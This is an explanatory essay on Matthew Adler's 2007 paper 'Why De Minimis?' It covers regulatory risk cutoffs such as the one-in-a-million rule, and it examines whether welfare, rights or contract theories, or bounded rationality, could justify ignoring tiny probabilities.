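# Matthew Adler's "Why De Minimis?" and whether tiny risks may be ignored

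## The 2007 paper and what it counts as a de minimis test

A de minimis risk is a risk so improbable that a decision-maker may disregard it. The phrase comes from an old legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and American regulators have applied the idea to cancer, floods, earthquakes and reactor accidents. In the best-known version, an agency does not regulate a chemical if it adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. Congress has often written safety statutes in absolute terms that no agency can realistically satisfy, or in terms too ambiguous to guide one, as Fiksel observed in *De Minimis Risk* (1987). Since no factory or food is free of all risk, officials needed a cutoff.

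In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler asked whether regulators can morally justify ignoring a risk because its probability is low. He concluded that regulators who had unlimited powers of reasoning and did what morality requires would use no such cutoff. Real regulators have limited time and ability, which may well justify some cutoffs as shortcuts, but nobody has a good method for telling which ones are justified. Adler therefore did not call for abolishing them all, but he objected that agencies rely on them everywhere and that scholars had been defending them on the wrong grounds.

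In June 2007, when Adler was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, its law school issued the paper as Research Paper 07-12 of its Institute for Law and Economics and as 07-26 in its series on public law and legal theory. The paper seems never to have been published in a journal. Duke University, where Adler has taught since 2012, lists it in a faculty database as a "journal article" but names no journal. Adler (2026) puts it under "Working Papers" in his own list of publications, and later scholars cite it as a research paper.

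"Why De Minimis?" is easy to confuse with two law review articles that Adler published around the same time. "Against 'Individual Risk'" (*University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, 2005) is much longer and criticizes one family of cutoffs, partly on the ground that agencies using them look at the risk to a single person and ignore how many people bear it. "Risk Equity" (*Harvard Environmental Law Review*, 2008) concerns fairness and proposes a way for regulators to measure how a policy distributes its effects across a population. Adler has continued to write about the ethics of fatal risks, most fully in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), though its index has no entry for "de minimis".

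### The definition

Adler defines a de minimis test as any step in a decision procedure at which the decision-maker determines whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, provided that the answer affects her choice. Writers on risk regulation sometimes use the term more narrowly, only for comparing some individual's risk of death with a number.

"Outcome" means any possible state of affairs, such as a particular man's death from cancer, an earthquake of a certain size, or the truth of a scientific model. Formally, an outcome is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete history of the universe, so "Matt gets cancer" is the set of all histories in which Matt gets cancer. This definition allows Adler to treat a fact of nature, such as how disease risk varies with dose, in the same way as a death.

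The probability can be epistemic, meaning how strongly someone believes that the outcome will occur, or frequentist, meaning how often a property turns up in a class of things, such as how many exposures out of a million cause cancer. To give one man a frequentist probability of cancer, an analyst has to place him in a class of similar people and count the cases. Agencies' numerical cutoffs for individual risk use frequencies. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, thought the Supreme Court had encouraged this practice with its 1980 decision on workplace benzene. The threshold can also be verbal, as when an official may ignore a hazard once she is "reasonably certain" that it will do no harm.

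A de minimis test can also use either simple or incremental probability, and the choice changes results a good deal. Suppose that Jim's chance of getting cancer is .01 if he is never exposed to some toxin and .0101 if he is. The simple probability that he gets cancer is about one in a hundred either way, which is not negligible. The incremental probability, the difference the exposure makes, is .0001, or one in ten thousand. Most numerical cutoffs for toxins concern the increment. Adler notes that one can also read them as cutoffs for the simple probability of a more specific outcome, that this toxin causes Jim's death.

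Finally, a probability may cover a lifetime or only a year, so thresholds that look alike can differ greatly. A one percent annual chance of a flood comes to about a 26 percent chance over thirty years.

### Five kinds of test

The definition covers five kinds of test that American agencies and analysts were using when Adler wrote. The numbers here are those he reported in 2007.

The most familiar de minimis tests are cutoffs for individual risk. An agency picks out a person by exposure rather than by name, estimates how much the hazard adds to that person's chance of death or cancer, and compares the result with a fixed figure. The table gives the main examples from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

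| Agency and subject | Person whose risk counts | Cutoff | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, carcinogenic air pollutants from industry | The most exposed person | 1 in 1,000,000 over a lifetime | Above it, EPA considers a stricter emission standard |
| EPA, inactive waste sites | Someone with "reasonable maximum exposure" | 1 in 1,000,000 over a lifetime | Below it, no clean-up requirement |
| FDA, carcinogenic food additives exempt from the Delaney Clause, a statutory ban | A consumer at the 90th percentile | 1 in 1,000,000 over a lifetime | FDA licenses uses that keep the risk at or below it |
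| OSHA, workplace carcinogens | A worker exposed for a whole working life | 1 in 1,000 over a lifetime | Substantially below it, no regulation |
| NRC, nuclear reactors | An average person living near the plant | 1 in 2,000,000 a year, for prompt death in a reactor accident | A safety goal for licensing and regulation |

Jim's added risk of one in ten thousand is a hundred times EPA's figure and a tenth of OSHA's, so whether it counts as negligible depends on whether he breathes the toxin at home or at work. The NRC's figure is the lowest in the table, but it is an annual risk, which would add up to about 35 in a million over seventy years beside a plant. The commission set it at one-tenth of one percent of the risk of prompt death that Americans generally face from all other accidents.

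For substances that do not cause cancer, agencies mostly used safety factors. Toxicologists have traditionally held that each person has a threshold dose below which such a substance does no harm. Regulators do not know anyone's threshold, so they take the highest dose that showed no adverse effect in animal tests and divide it, typically by 100, to allow for differences between animals and humans and among humans. If that dose were 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the FDA would license an additive only if a consumer at the 90th percentile took in no more than half a milligram per kilogram. Adler classes this calculation with the one-in-a-million rule, although it contains no probability, because dividing by 100 does not make harm impossible. He quotes the toxicologist Rodricks and colleagues, who call the factor an accepted stopping point. A factor of 200 or 1,000 would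 give more assurance, they say, and only an infinite factor would give complete assurance. Dividing by 100 makes harm "very unlikely", which is a probability threshold expressed in words.

The third kind concerns scientific models. An analyst rarely knows which model of a toxin's spread or effects is true. A Bayesian analyst, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them on evidence, gives each candidate model a probability and averages over them all. But infinitely many curves could relate dose to disease, and a reasonable person would give a very large number of them a nonzero probability. Adler argues that the analyst must drop the improbable ones, since nobody can work through them all. He adds that the leading American health and safety agencies had generally resisted the Bayesian method, so his evidence here comes mainly from scholarship. This kind fits his definition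 least well of the five, because an analyst who takes three curves from the textbook and never considers the others has not compared anything with a threshold, even though her answer is the same as if she had.

Engineers who protect against natural hazards use extreme event cutoffs. They find the magnitude that a flood or earthquake has only a small chance of exceeding in a given year, design for everything up to that magnitude, and ignore anything beyond it. The "100-year flood", which has a one percent chance of being exceeded in any year, was central to the National Flood Insurance Program, and the Army Corps of Engineers designed many levees to hold it. For urban levees the Corps typically used a larger flood, in practice roughly the 500-year flood. Building codes commonly aimed to keep buildings standing in anything up to the 475-year earthquake. A building that stands for fifty years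 has about a one in ten chance of experiencing a stronger one.

A structure can also fail in an event it was meant to survive. A levee built for the 100-year flood may collapse in a smaller one, or debris in the channel may push the water over the top. The fifth kind of test deals with this residual probability of failure, given that the event is not extreme. The Corps historically handled overtopping by making its levees three feet higher, which left a small but nonzero probability.

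These thresholds range from one in a hundred per year to one in a million per lifetime, and some are not numerical. Under each of them, a probability on one side of the line counts in one way, and a probability on the other side counts differently or is ignored.

### What a test does to the decision

The cutoff can affect the final choice in three ways. In the simplest procedure, the agency permits a hazard below the cutoff and bans one above it. Other procedures use the cutoff as a screen. The agency does nothing more about a hazard below it and studies one above it more fully, perhaps with a cost-benefit analysis. EPA's rule for air pollutants worked roughly like this, since crossing the cutoff only obliged the agency to consider a stricter standard. In the third, less visible role, officials always carry out the full analysis but first remove the improbable outcomes from it, as with discarded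 models and floods beyond the design flood.

Deletion differs from the standard method of choosing under uncertainty, which is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a city can pay for one of two projects. A higher levee would save 5,000 lives if a very large flood came this year, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Safer road junctions would save three lives for certain. The levee's expected value is 5,000 × 0.001, or five lives, against three for the junctions. A planner who ignores every flood rarer than the 100-year flood gives the levee an expected value of zero and builds the junctions.

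Adler's main version of the method uses social welfare instead of lives saved. It assigns each possible history of the world a number for how good it is, based on how well everyone's life goes in it, and the regulator chooses the policy with the highest expected number. The number can be the sum of people's well-being, or it can also depend on how that well-being is distributed.

### Ideal theory and bounded rationality

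For Adler, whether the planner who builds the junctions is making a mistake depends on what kind of reasoner the advice is for. Ideal moral theory is meant for decision-makers who are fully rational and do what it requires. A fully rational regulator in this sense does not know whether the flood will come, but she has a coherent probability for every possible outcome, unlimited memory, and the ability to do any calculation instantly and without effort.

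Actual officials have none of these powers, and the economist Herbert Simon's term for their condition is bounded rationality. It is not the same thing as ignorance. An official who does not know whether a solvent causes cancer lacks information, and so might the ideal regulator. An official who has all the studies in front of her, but cannot work through every combination of exposure model and dose curve before her deadline, is up against the limits of her own reasoning. (Real officials may also be biased or careless about their duties, a separate departure from the ideal that Adler thinks gives cutoffs less support.)

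A cutoff needs a different defence in each setting. For the ideal regulator, someone would have to show that ignoring a small probability gives the right answer. For the bounded regulator, it would be enough to show that the time and effort the cutoff saves outweigh the harm from the bad decisions it causes. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer could differ between levees and food additives.

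Adler criticizes earlier writers because almost none of them drew this distinction. Virtually all of them, he says, discussed the case for cutoffs without mentioning the limits of the people applying them. Scholars had debated whether cutoffs were justified, and where to set them, most actively from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Interest had since faded, but the cutoffs stayed in use. One recurring proposal was that a risk may count as negligible when it would cause too few deaths to detect in the statistics. But the ideal regulator can lack this information too, and lacking it gives no reason to think that a cutoff would improve her calculations.

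## The case that a fully rational regulator would use no cutoff

Adler examined theories that aim at good outcomes, theories of rights and social contract theories, and found no cutoff that an ideal regulator would use under any of them. His argument is much more rigorous for theories about outcomes than for contract theories.

### Welfare and health

Welfare consequentialism is the view that morality aims at good outcomes, and that only people's well-being makes an outcome good or bad. Its ideal regulator chooses the policy with the highest expected social welfare. Write w for a possible world, P(w | A) for her degree of belief that w will turn out to be the actual world if she chooses policy A, and s(w) for the social value of w. The expected social welfare of A is then

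Σ P(w | A) × s(w), summed over all possible worlds.

Now take any outcome O, such as a flood that overtops a levee. Every possible world lies either inside O or outside it, so the sum splits in two:

value of A = P(O | A) × (expected welfare if O occurs) + (1 − P(O | A)) × (expected welfare if O does not occur).

The regulator uses the same formula whether O is likely or not. O's weight is proportional to its probability, so it reaches zero only when the probability does. A lower probability also need not change how much welfare there would be if O happened. The formula does not include incremental probabilities, on which most cutoffs for toxins rely.

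Suppose that an accident has a probability of 5 in 10 million and would destroy 2 billion units of welfare, and that a precaution would eliminate the risk but reduce welfare by 400 units. The expected loss from the accident is 0.0000005 × 2,000,000,000, or 1,000 units, so a regulator who maximizes expected welfare takes the precaution. A regulator who ignores every probability below one in a million treats the expected loss as zero and rejects the precaution.

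In the example, the precaution breaks even at a probability of 2 in 10 million, where the expected loss is 400 units. Below that, it costs more than it is worth. The break-even probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss, so it changes whenever either of them does, and no cutoff fixed in advance can match it in every case. If the accident would destroy only 2 million units, the precaution would be worth buying only at probabilities above 2 in 10,000.

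The ideal regulator has no reason to use a cutoff, even as an approximation. Adler grants that it may be a good one, since treating a very small probability as zero will often barely change the number the formula gives a policy. But an approximation is useful only when the exact answer is hard to work out, and the ideal regulator can work it out without effort. Any rule that is not equivalent to the formula will pick a different policy in some possible case, so she would be accepting errors, however rare, for no benefit. Saved effort or tighter control over officials could make up for those errors only outside ideal theory.

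The argument also holds for a regulator who puts health first. Many safety statutes give health and survival priority over other parts of well-being, and many scholars of risk regulation seem to support that priority. Such a regulator can replace s(w) with a function h(w) that measures only how healthy people are and how long they live, perhaps with extra weight for the sickest. She then maximizes Σ P(w | A) × h(w), and this sum splits around any outcome in the same way.

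The algebra is sound, but the conclusion follows almost at once from the decision to use expected values, because any rule that multiplies value by probability will lack a threshold. Adler acknowledges that this decision is a premise. He calls expected utility theory "our best normative account of choice under uncertainty" and says that no real competitor has emerged among consequentialists, though he concedes in a footnote that a consequentialist might perhaps adopt a non-standard account. Some philosophers defend accounts on which even an ideal reasoner may ignore tiny probabilities, and the formula by itself is no argument against them.

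### Rights

Theories of rights need separate treatment because they include side constraints. These are moral rules against acts such as killing, and they hold even when breaking one would prevent more such acts by others. For example, a side constraint forbids Ann to kill one person even to stop Bob from killing two. No single ranking of possible worlds, shared by Ann and Bob, can represent this rule, so the argument about expected welfare does not apply to these theories.

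A cutoff also has some intuitive appeal under side constraints, which protect each person from being wronged. It is natural to think that exposing a neighbour to a minute risk does not wrong her. Adler therefore concentrates on cutoffs for individual risk. He finds it very hard to see how rights could support the other kinds, such as ignoring improbable floods or dose curves.

Deontologists, who defend side constraints, disagree about whether the constraint forbids causing death or imposing a risk of death. If it forbids causing death, then with a cutoff added, an act would break the constraint only if it killed someone and had been likely enough to do so. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, plays Russian roulette on another person with a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and the bomb explodes. The risk was a tenth of EPA's figure for air pollutants, yet most deontologists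 who have written about such cases think the player has wronged the victim.

Adler thinks a cutoff is the wrong way to allow for the benefits of risky acts, even if it applies only to unintended deaths. The argument for such a cutoff is that driving to work has benefits, and morality should not forbid it because of a small danger to pedestrians. Adler agrees that benefits matter, but thinks it is enough to let the constraint give way when an act does enough good.

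Adler illustrates the difference with a chemical that harms only people who have a very rare genetic mutation. One form of the chemical makes them die early, and another does too but greatly improves their health while they live. A polluter releases the chemical, and someone with the mutation dies. The chance that any given person has the mutation is below the cutoff, so under a constraint with a cutoff, the polluter did nothing wrong whichever form he released. Under a constraint that can be overridden only by benefits, he was wrong to release the form with no benefit, which seems right, but whether he was wrong to release the other form is open to argument.

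The old proposal to ignore risks that cause too few deaths to detect seems more promising if regulators are protecting rights than if they are promoting welfare, because an accusation of wrongful killing requires proof. But proof matters more to courts, which act after a death, than to regulators, who try to prevent one. Also, the size of a risk does not determine how hard it is to prove that it caused a death. A poison that rarely kills might leave an unmistakable trace when it does. And if a factory raises a man's chance of dying of cancer from 2 in 10 to 3 in 10, and he dies of it, it may be impossible to show that the factory was responsible, even though an added risk of 1 in 10 is far from negligible.

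A harder problem is how someone who cannot foresee the future should obey a constraint on causing death. If she must avoid every act that might kill without doing enough good, she cannot act at all, since any act might. A cutoff would let her act by exempting the smallest risks. Adler replies that a cutoff of one in a million would not permit very much. He puts the chance that his driving kills a pedestrian and himself at one in a million or more, so even ordinary driving would be forbidden. He also sees nothing to justify one threshold over another.

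This is the weakest of his replies, since a defender could choose a higher number. Deontologists had said little about the question when he wrote, but they have since said a good deal, and some accept cutoffs. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) cites eight works for the idea that absolutists may ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty, seven of which appeared after Adler's paper. Absolutists hold that no amount of good can justify breaking a duty. If they treat a killing as infinitely bad, then every act with any chance of killing is also infinitely bad, and all such acts are equally bad. If they instead rank duty strictly ahead of everything else, they must always choose the act least likely to kill, which leaves them able to do very little.

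A cutoff solves this problem for absolutists but creates others. Barrington imagines two military commanders who want to test identical missiles and who ignore probabilities below 0.3 percent. Each missile has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. Boris's would then hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so he may not fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2 percent chance of being hit, which is below the threshold, so she ignores both risks and fires. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) points to a related paradox in which each of two acts is permissible but the pair is not. Two acts that each carried a 0.2 percent chance of killing someone would pass the commanders' test individually but fail it together. Adler's remedy thus does not remove absolutists' reason for wanting a cutoff, though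 the cutoff serves them badly.

Another argument concerns compensation. Many deontologists think that a person who justifiably infringes a right still owes its holder compensation. A starving hiker may break into a cabin and eat the food, but must pay for it. The dead cannot be compensated, so compensation for a fatal risk would have to come beforehand. Perhaps people who all impose the same risk on one another, as drivers do, have compensated each other by accepting it. The level of risk common to the group would then serve as a cutoff, with ordinary driving below it and reckless driving above it.

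Adler finds it odd to forbid the death and then demand compensation only for the risk. He also thinks the argument misidentifies what compensates people for risk. A driver benefits from the use of a car, not from the danger that other drivers are in. If she values that use highly, it may make up for an unusually high risk. Equal risk does not compensate the members of a group if the practice that exposes them to it benefits none of them enough.

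Suppose now that the constraint forbids imposing a risk, whether or not anyone dies. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right against every imposed risk, however small, and that the good needed to justify an infringement grows with the size of the risk. A drive in the country therefore needs very little justification. He rejects limiting the right to high risks, partly because of the following case. A man can dump a noxious chemical into a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or into a river, which gives each of a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If only the higher risk infringes a right, using the river infringes no one's right, even though it would cause one expected death and using the pond would cause only 0.00001.

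Adler gives a numerical version of this kind of view, in which a risky activity is permissible only if its expected benefits are at least m times its expected cost in deaths, where m is greater than 1. If m were 1, only net benefit would matter. He applies the rule to variations on an example in which a polluting process saves $70 million a year compared with a cleaner one but causes ten more deaths a year on average. He values each death at $6 million, a "value of statistical life" of the sort that economists use in cost-benefit analysis.

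| Version of the process | Highest individual risk | Expected deaths a year | Cost of the deaths | Savings | Savings divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.17 |
| Risk cut a hundredfold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $70 million | 117 |
| Risk and savings both cut a hundredfold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | 1.17 |

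Any deontologist will want m well above 1.17, so the original process is wrong. When only the risk falls, the savings are 117 times the cost and the process may well be permissible. When the savings fall too, the process is wrong again, although nobody bears a risk above one in a million. The two safer versions impose the same risks but deserve opposite verdicts, so no cutoff for individual risk could separate them.

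However, the same arithmetic can also permit the bomb game. At $6 million a death, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone has an expected cost of 60 cents. Even if m were 100, the game would be permissible for a player who valued the thrill at more than $60. McCarthy's answer to such cases is that intentions can matter as well as risks and benefits. Someone who plays Russian roulette means to impose the risk, while a driver merely foresees it.

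Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, doubts that intentions can play this role. He imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays Russian roulette on his neighbour because someone has promised him toast if he does. There is one bullet among a huge number of revolvers, so the risk can be as low as one likes. The man wants only toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, just like a man who switches on a working toaster and creates a tiny risk of a fatal fire. Yet bystanders could rightly use force against the roulette player but not against the man with the working toaster. Smith also objects that if making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, as McCarthy's view implies, then a wish for toast can override a right, which makes rights look trivial.

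Smith's own solution sets a threshold for normic risk instead of probability. Normic risk depends on how much special explanation a harm would need. A fatal toaster fire would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, while a fatal shot in Russian roulette would not, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and might as easily have been in that one. This supports the idea that some risks are too slight to infringe anyone's rights, but it doesn't support a one-in-a-million rule, because roulette remains a high normic risk however many revolvers there are. Smith allows that one could accept a probability threshold as well, so that a risk infringes a right if it is high in either sense. Even then, a low probability would not be enough to show that an act infringes no one's rights.

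### Hypothetical contracts

Contractarians derive moral requirements from what people would agree to in a suitable hypothetical contract. Adler is more tentative about them, because they disagree over what the parties to the contract care about and how those parties choose, and few of them had written about risk regulation. He works out one case, in which self-interested parties judge a particular government decision.

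Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that rational parties would maximize their own expected utility. Each party would then calculate as the welfare regulator does, without a cutoff, but would consider her own interests instead of social welfare.

A cutoff might still enter when the official combines the parties' numbers into one decision. Adler assumes only that the official must choose an option that every party ranks highest. He conjectures that any procedure with a de minimis test will break this rule in some case, but does not try to prove it in general. He does argue that a procedure that deletes improbable outcomes will break it, because however low the threshold, the stakes can be high enough that deleting an outcome changes which option ranks highest. If the parties all have the same interests, the ranking changes for all of them.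 The invented accident with the 400-unit precaution is such a case if everyone shares the loss and the cost equally. All the parties would want the precaution, but an official with a one-in-a-million cutoff would refuse it.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave his parties a different rule. Under maximin, a person picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad, regardless of how likely that result is. This is close to the opposite of the de minimis test, because a very improbable disaster can settle her choice. Harsanyi illustrates this with a choice between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so anyone who follows maximin must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. She could take the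 better job if she ignored crashes below some probability, but then she would no longer be following maximin.

Someone who follows maximin may be indifferent to a small change in probability, as regulators are when an added risk falls below their cutoff, but she is just as indifferent to large changes. In Adler's example, one policy gives her a 1 percent chance of dying young from a terribly painful disease and another gives her a 51 percent chance. The worst result is the same under both, so maximin gives her no reason to prefer the safer policy.

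Adler leaves other versions of the contract unresolved. If the parties also care about other people, he expects them to choose no cutoff, since none of their likely motives (their own interests, their families' interests, the general welfare, moral rights) includes one. If they choose general rules instead of judging single decisions, whether they would include cutoffs depends on why they need rules. Rules for people with limited reasoning ability might well include cutoffs, but that case falls outside ideal theory. If the parties have some other reason for choosing rules, he says only that the case for cutoffs is "less clear".

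Contractarians have since written much more about risk, without settling how it should count. On the ex ante view, as Smith describes it, a person's complaint about a risk weakens as the harm becomes less probable, and the right act is roughly the one that minimises the strongest individual complaint. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a variant that discounts complaints by objective risk instead of the epistemic risk used in the standard version. Neither version contains a cutoff, because even a heavily discounted complaint still counts. But if only the strongest complaint matters, the number of people at risk makes no difference. In McCarthy's dumping case, the neighbour at the pond has a complaint ten times as strong as anyone's on the river, so the chemical should go into the river. A cutoff set between the two risks would lead to the same choice.

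## Whether limited time and ability justify a cutoff

No regulator can apply the formula for expected social welfare, which sums over every possible history of the world. Adler points out that a human brain could not store even one such history. Analysts therefore use simplifications. Economists who study taxation, for instance, often treat well-being as if it depended only on consumption and leisure, leaving out factors such as health and friendship. They predict consumption and leisure with simplified models of the economy, and sum over a manageable set of roughly described cases. Adler regards a cutoff as another such simplification.

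Recent theoretical work supports the premise that the full calculation is out of reach. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers someone who sees a signal and must then choose from a short, fixed list of actions, such as a regulator reading the result of a drug's safety test. The regulator knows how the test works, but she still has to calculate how likely this result would be if the drug were safe and if it were not. Liu proved, on a standard assumption about computation, that no efficient method finds the best action in every such problem unless one action is best in every state of the world. This holds even when only two signals are possible.

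This result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that any particular agency's problem is intractable. It also implies that a cutoff that deletes improbable states removes the difficulty Liu identified only if one action is best in all the remaining states, and then the regulator no longer needs the test result.

### What a cutoff saves

Dropping improbable models reduces the number of combinations an analyst must work through and can reduce the detail she must specify. For example, an analyst with four models of how a toxin spreads and five curves relating dose to disease has twenty combinations to work through. A sixth curve would add four more, and if it depended on something the others leave out, such as diet, she would have to specify people's diets as well.

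For natural hazards, the analyst divides the possibilities into outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, such as floods of different sizes. She removes those below the threshold and keeps, say, O₁ to Oₖ. Their probabilities now add up to less than one, so under Adler's version of the rule she divides by their total:

value of A = [P(O₁ | A) × V₁ + … + P(Oₖ | A) × Vₖ] ÷ [P(O₁ | A) + … + P(Oₖ | A)],

where each V is the expected welfare of policy A if that outcome occurs.

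Suppose a town has a 95 percent chance of no flood this year, a 4.9 percent chance of a flood that kills 20 people, and a 0.1 percent chance of one that kills 5,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.98 + 5, or 5.98. A planner who ignores floods with a probability below 1 percent is left with 0.98. Dividing by 0.999, so that the remaining probabilities add up to one, raises this only to 0.981, which restores almost none of the 5 expected deaths from the ignored flood.

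Cutoffs for individual risk can save effort when agencies use them as screens. In Adler's example, a regulator compares two policies. If they change nobody's chance of cancer by more than some small amount, she picks the less intensive one, which means doing nothing rather than regulating, or choosing the directive that costs less to comply with. Otherwise she does the full analysis. The screen also takes time, because she must estimate the individual risk for every hazard. If the full analysis takes 100 days, the screen 20 and identifying the less intensive policy 5, the procedure saves time overall only if more than about 21 percent of hazards fall below the cutoff.

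A rule can save effort and still be a bad rule. Flipping a coin would take less effort than any analysis, and an agency that ignored every individual cancer risk below 1 in 10 would have few cancer risks left to study. Adler also warns that the outcomes deleted from an analysis may together be fairly likely. If an analyst deletes 200 mutually exclusive outcomes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, she ignores a 2 percent chance that one of them will happen.

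How much this matters depends on how the deleted outcomes differ from the ones the analyst kept. With rescaling, the error in a policy's value equals the total probability of the deleted outcomes multiplied by the difference between their average value and that of the kept outcomes. If the 200 outcomes would kill 1,000 people on average and the others would kill one, she underestimates expected deaths by 0.02 × 999, or about 20. If both groups would kill the same number on average, she makes no error. Adler's own example is an analyst who uses only the models that most experts support. Her estimate will be very inaccurate if the less popular models tend to predict much more or much less harm.

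### Deciding whether the shortcut pays

Adler thinks nobody knows how to apply the obvious standard for a cutoff, which is expected welfare with the time and effort of calculating taken into account.

Suppose a regulator can choose among several policies either by evaluating them all with her full formula or by using a cutoff. To compare the two methods by expected welfare, she needs to know which policy the full formula would select, and she can find that out only by running it. She then has to work out the value of reaching that policy by that method, taking into account the time and resources the analysis uses. So the comparison takes more work than the calculation she hoped to avoid. An adviser with unlimited powers of reasoning could make the comparison for her, but it would be irrational for her to make it herself.

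The same problem arises earlier, when she picks the simplified measure of welfare and the simplified models that make up her "full" formula. She cannot use the ideal formula to choose between two sets of simplifications, and if she uses a third simplified method, she has to justify that one too. Adler notes that most of the extensive work on mental shortcuts in psychology and economics describes how people do reason, and that decision theorists have no widely accepted account of how people with limited abilities ought to reason.

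Adler's argument is most convincing for a single decision. An agency that applies one cutoff to hundreds of chemicals could do the full analysis for a random sample of them and see how often the cutoff changed the choice and how much was lost as a result. The expense of these analyses would be spread over all the other chemicals. The sample would provide evidence about that particular cutoff, which is more than Adler's argument seems to allow. It would not settle which simplified measure of welfare to use, though, and a modest sample could easily miss the one chemical for which a small probability matters enormously.

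Economists use value-of-information analysis to decide whether further study is worth its cost. The method helps a regulator who lacks facts but can calculate easily, but it adds to the work of one who lacks the time or ability to calculate. For each result that a study might produce, the analyst must find the policy that would then be best. She weights the values of these policies by the probability of each result, takes account of the cost of the study, and compares the total with the value of the best policy she could choose now. A study with three possible results therefore requires her to evaluate the whole set of policies four times, once for each result and once without the study.

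Philosophers have since worked on the general problem. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes it as explaining what makes it rational to stop at some point, as people do in daily life. Some theorists look for a solution in the mathematical limit of the series of higher-order decisions, and others say that a person may stop once a choice is good enough. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, finds both answers unsatisfactory because people do not face infinite series of decisions, and because someone who wants a good enough choice still has to decide what counts as good enough and how to search for it.

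Thorstad proposes to judge actions and decision procedures separately. Each is rational if no available alternative has higher expected utility, but for procedures this includes the time and effort spent deliberating. His example is a traveller who books the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. If she misses an excellent $100 room six miles away, her booking is irrational, but her way of searching may still have been rational. Similarly, a cutoff could be a good rule for levee planners even if it sometimes leads them to build the wrong levee.

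This is a standard for when a cutoff is justified, and the regulator's cutoff can meet it without her having to prove that it does. Adler's imaginary adviser would use the same standard. But Thorstad does not give a method for identifying good cutoffs. He does mention that shortcuts can also be rational because simple rules sometimes outperform complex ones, even when effort is not a constraint. That might help to defend cutoffs if, for example, most estimates of very small probabilities were little better than noise, but someone would have to show that this is true of the estimates agencies use.

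In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, a later summary of his book, Thorstad considers the harm a shortcut risks when judging whether it is justified. He might defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. A cutoff based on probability alone does poorly by this standard, because it treats an outcome that kills one person the same as one that kills thousands.

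Liu's results favour a different shortcut, simulating cases at random and choosing the action that does best in the sample. When the number of possible signals is limited, this method is efficient and, with high confidence, does nearly as well on average as the ideal reasoner. It may still lead to a bad choice after some rare signals. Liu does not compare sampling with cutoffs, but sampling has the advantage of not needing a threshold.

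### Cutoffs as a check on officials

Adler considers a second defence of cutoffs, based on officials' motives. An agency may have a mistaken idea of the public interest or favour the firms it regulates. Some legal scholars argue that such an agency can too easily manipulate cost-benefit analysis. The law might therefore do better to impose a simple rule that courts can enforce, even if a conscientious official would sometimes make better decisions without it.

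Adler doubts that cutoffs are this simple. Courts cannot easily enforce a verbal cutoff such as "highly unlikely", because people disagree about which probabilities the phrase covers. A numerical cutoff is precise, but an agency can apply it only after a risk assessment, and experts regularly dispute those. It is far harder to check an agency's estimate of a cancer risk than to check whether a car is going 55 miles per hour or whether the president is at least 35. Adler also knew of no good evidence that risk assessments were harder to manipulate than cost-benefit analyses.

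A defender of cutoffs could reply that a cost-benefit analysis usually contains a risk assessment plus estimates of costs and a value for each life saved, so an agency that only compares a risk with a cutoff has fewer figures to distort. But the decision then depends on one estimate. An official who wants to leave a chemical unregulated need only move its estimated risk from just above the cutoff to just below it.

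### Local and global cutoffs

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, are more pessimistic than Adler. They argue that cutoffs have no place in ideal decision theory and are of doubtful use even to people with limited abilities. They acknowledge that Adler claimed only a "potential" justification for some version of the principle and said that no particular version had one yet.

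Lundgren and Stefánsson begin with the size of the population. The philosopher Martin Peterson wrote in 2002 that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. They reply that if 10²⁰ people faced such a risk, we should expect it to kill a hundred million of them. Among 100 people, by contrast, even a risk of 1 in 10,000 might seem small enough to ignore. They conclude that any sensible threshold must depend on context, including how many people bear the risk.

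But then someone has to decide which population to consider. Suppose a chemical gives each resident of 1,000 towns, each with 10,000 people, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A town that considers only its own residents expects 0.01 deaths and may call the risk negligible. If every town does so, 10 million people are exposed and the expected number of deaths is ten. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. A cutoff meant for risks that almost certainly make no difference would then let the towns ignore a chemical that is almost certain to kill someone.

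The alternative is to apply the cutoff to everyone. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a regulator would then have to consider future people as well as present ones, and the other chemicals society is likely to introduce. No real official could do this, and perhaps not even a perfect reasoner could if the future is partly undetermined. The cutoff would therefore save no effort. If officials may choose freely between the local and the global view, they can reach contradictory conclusions about the same risk.

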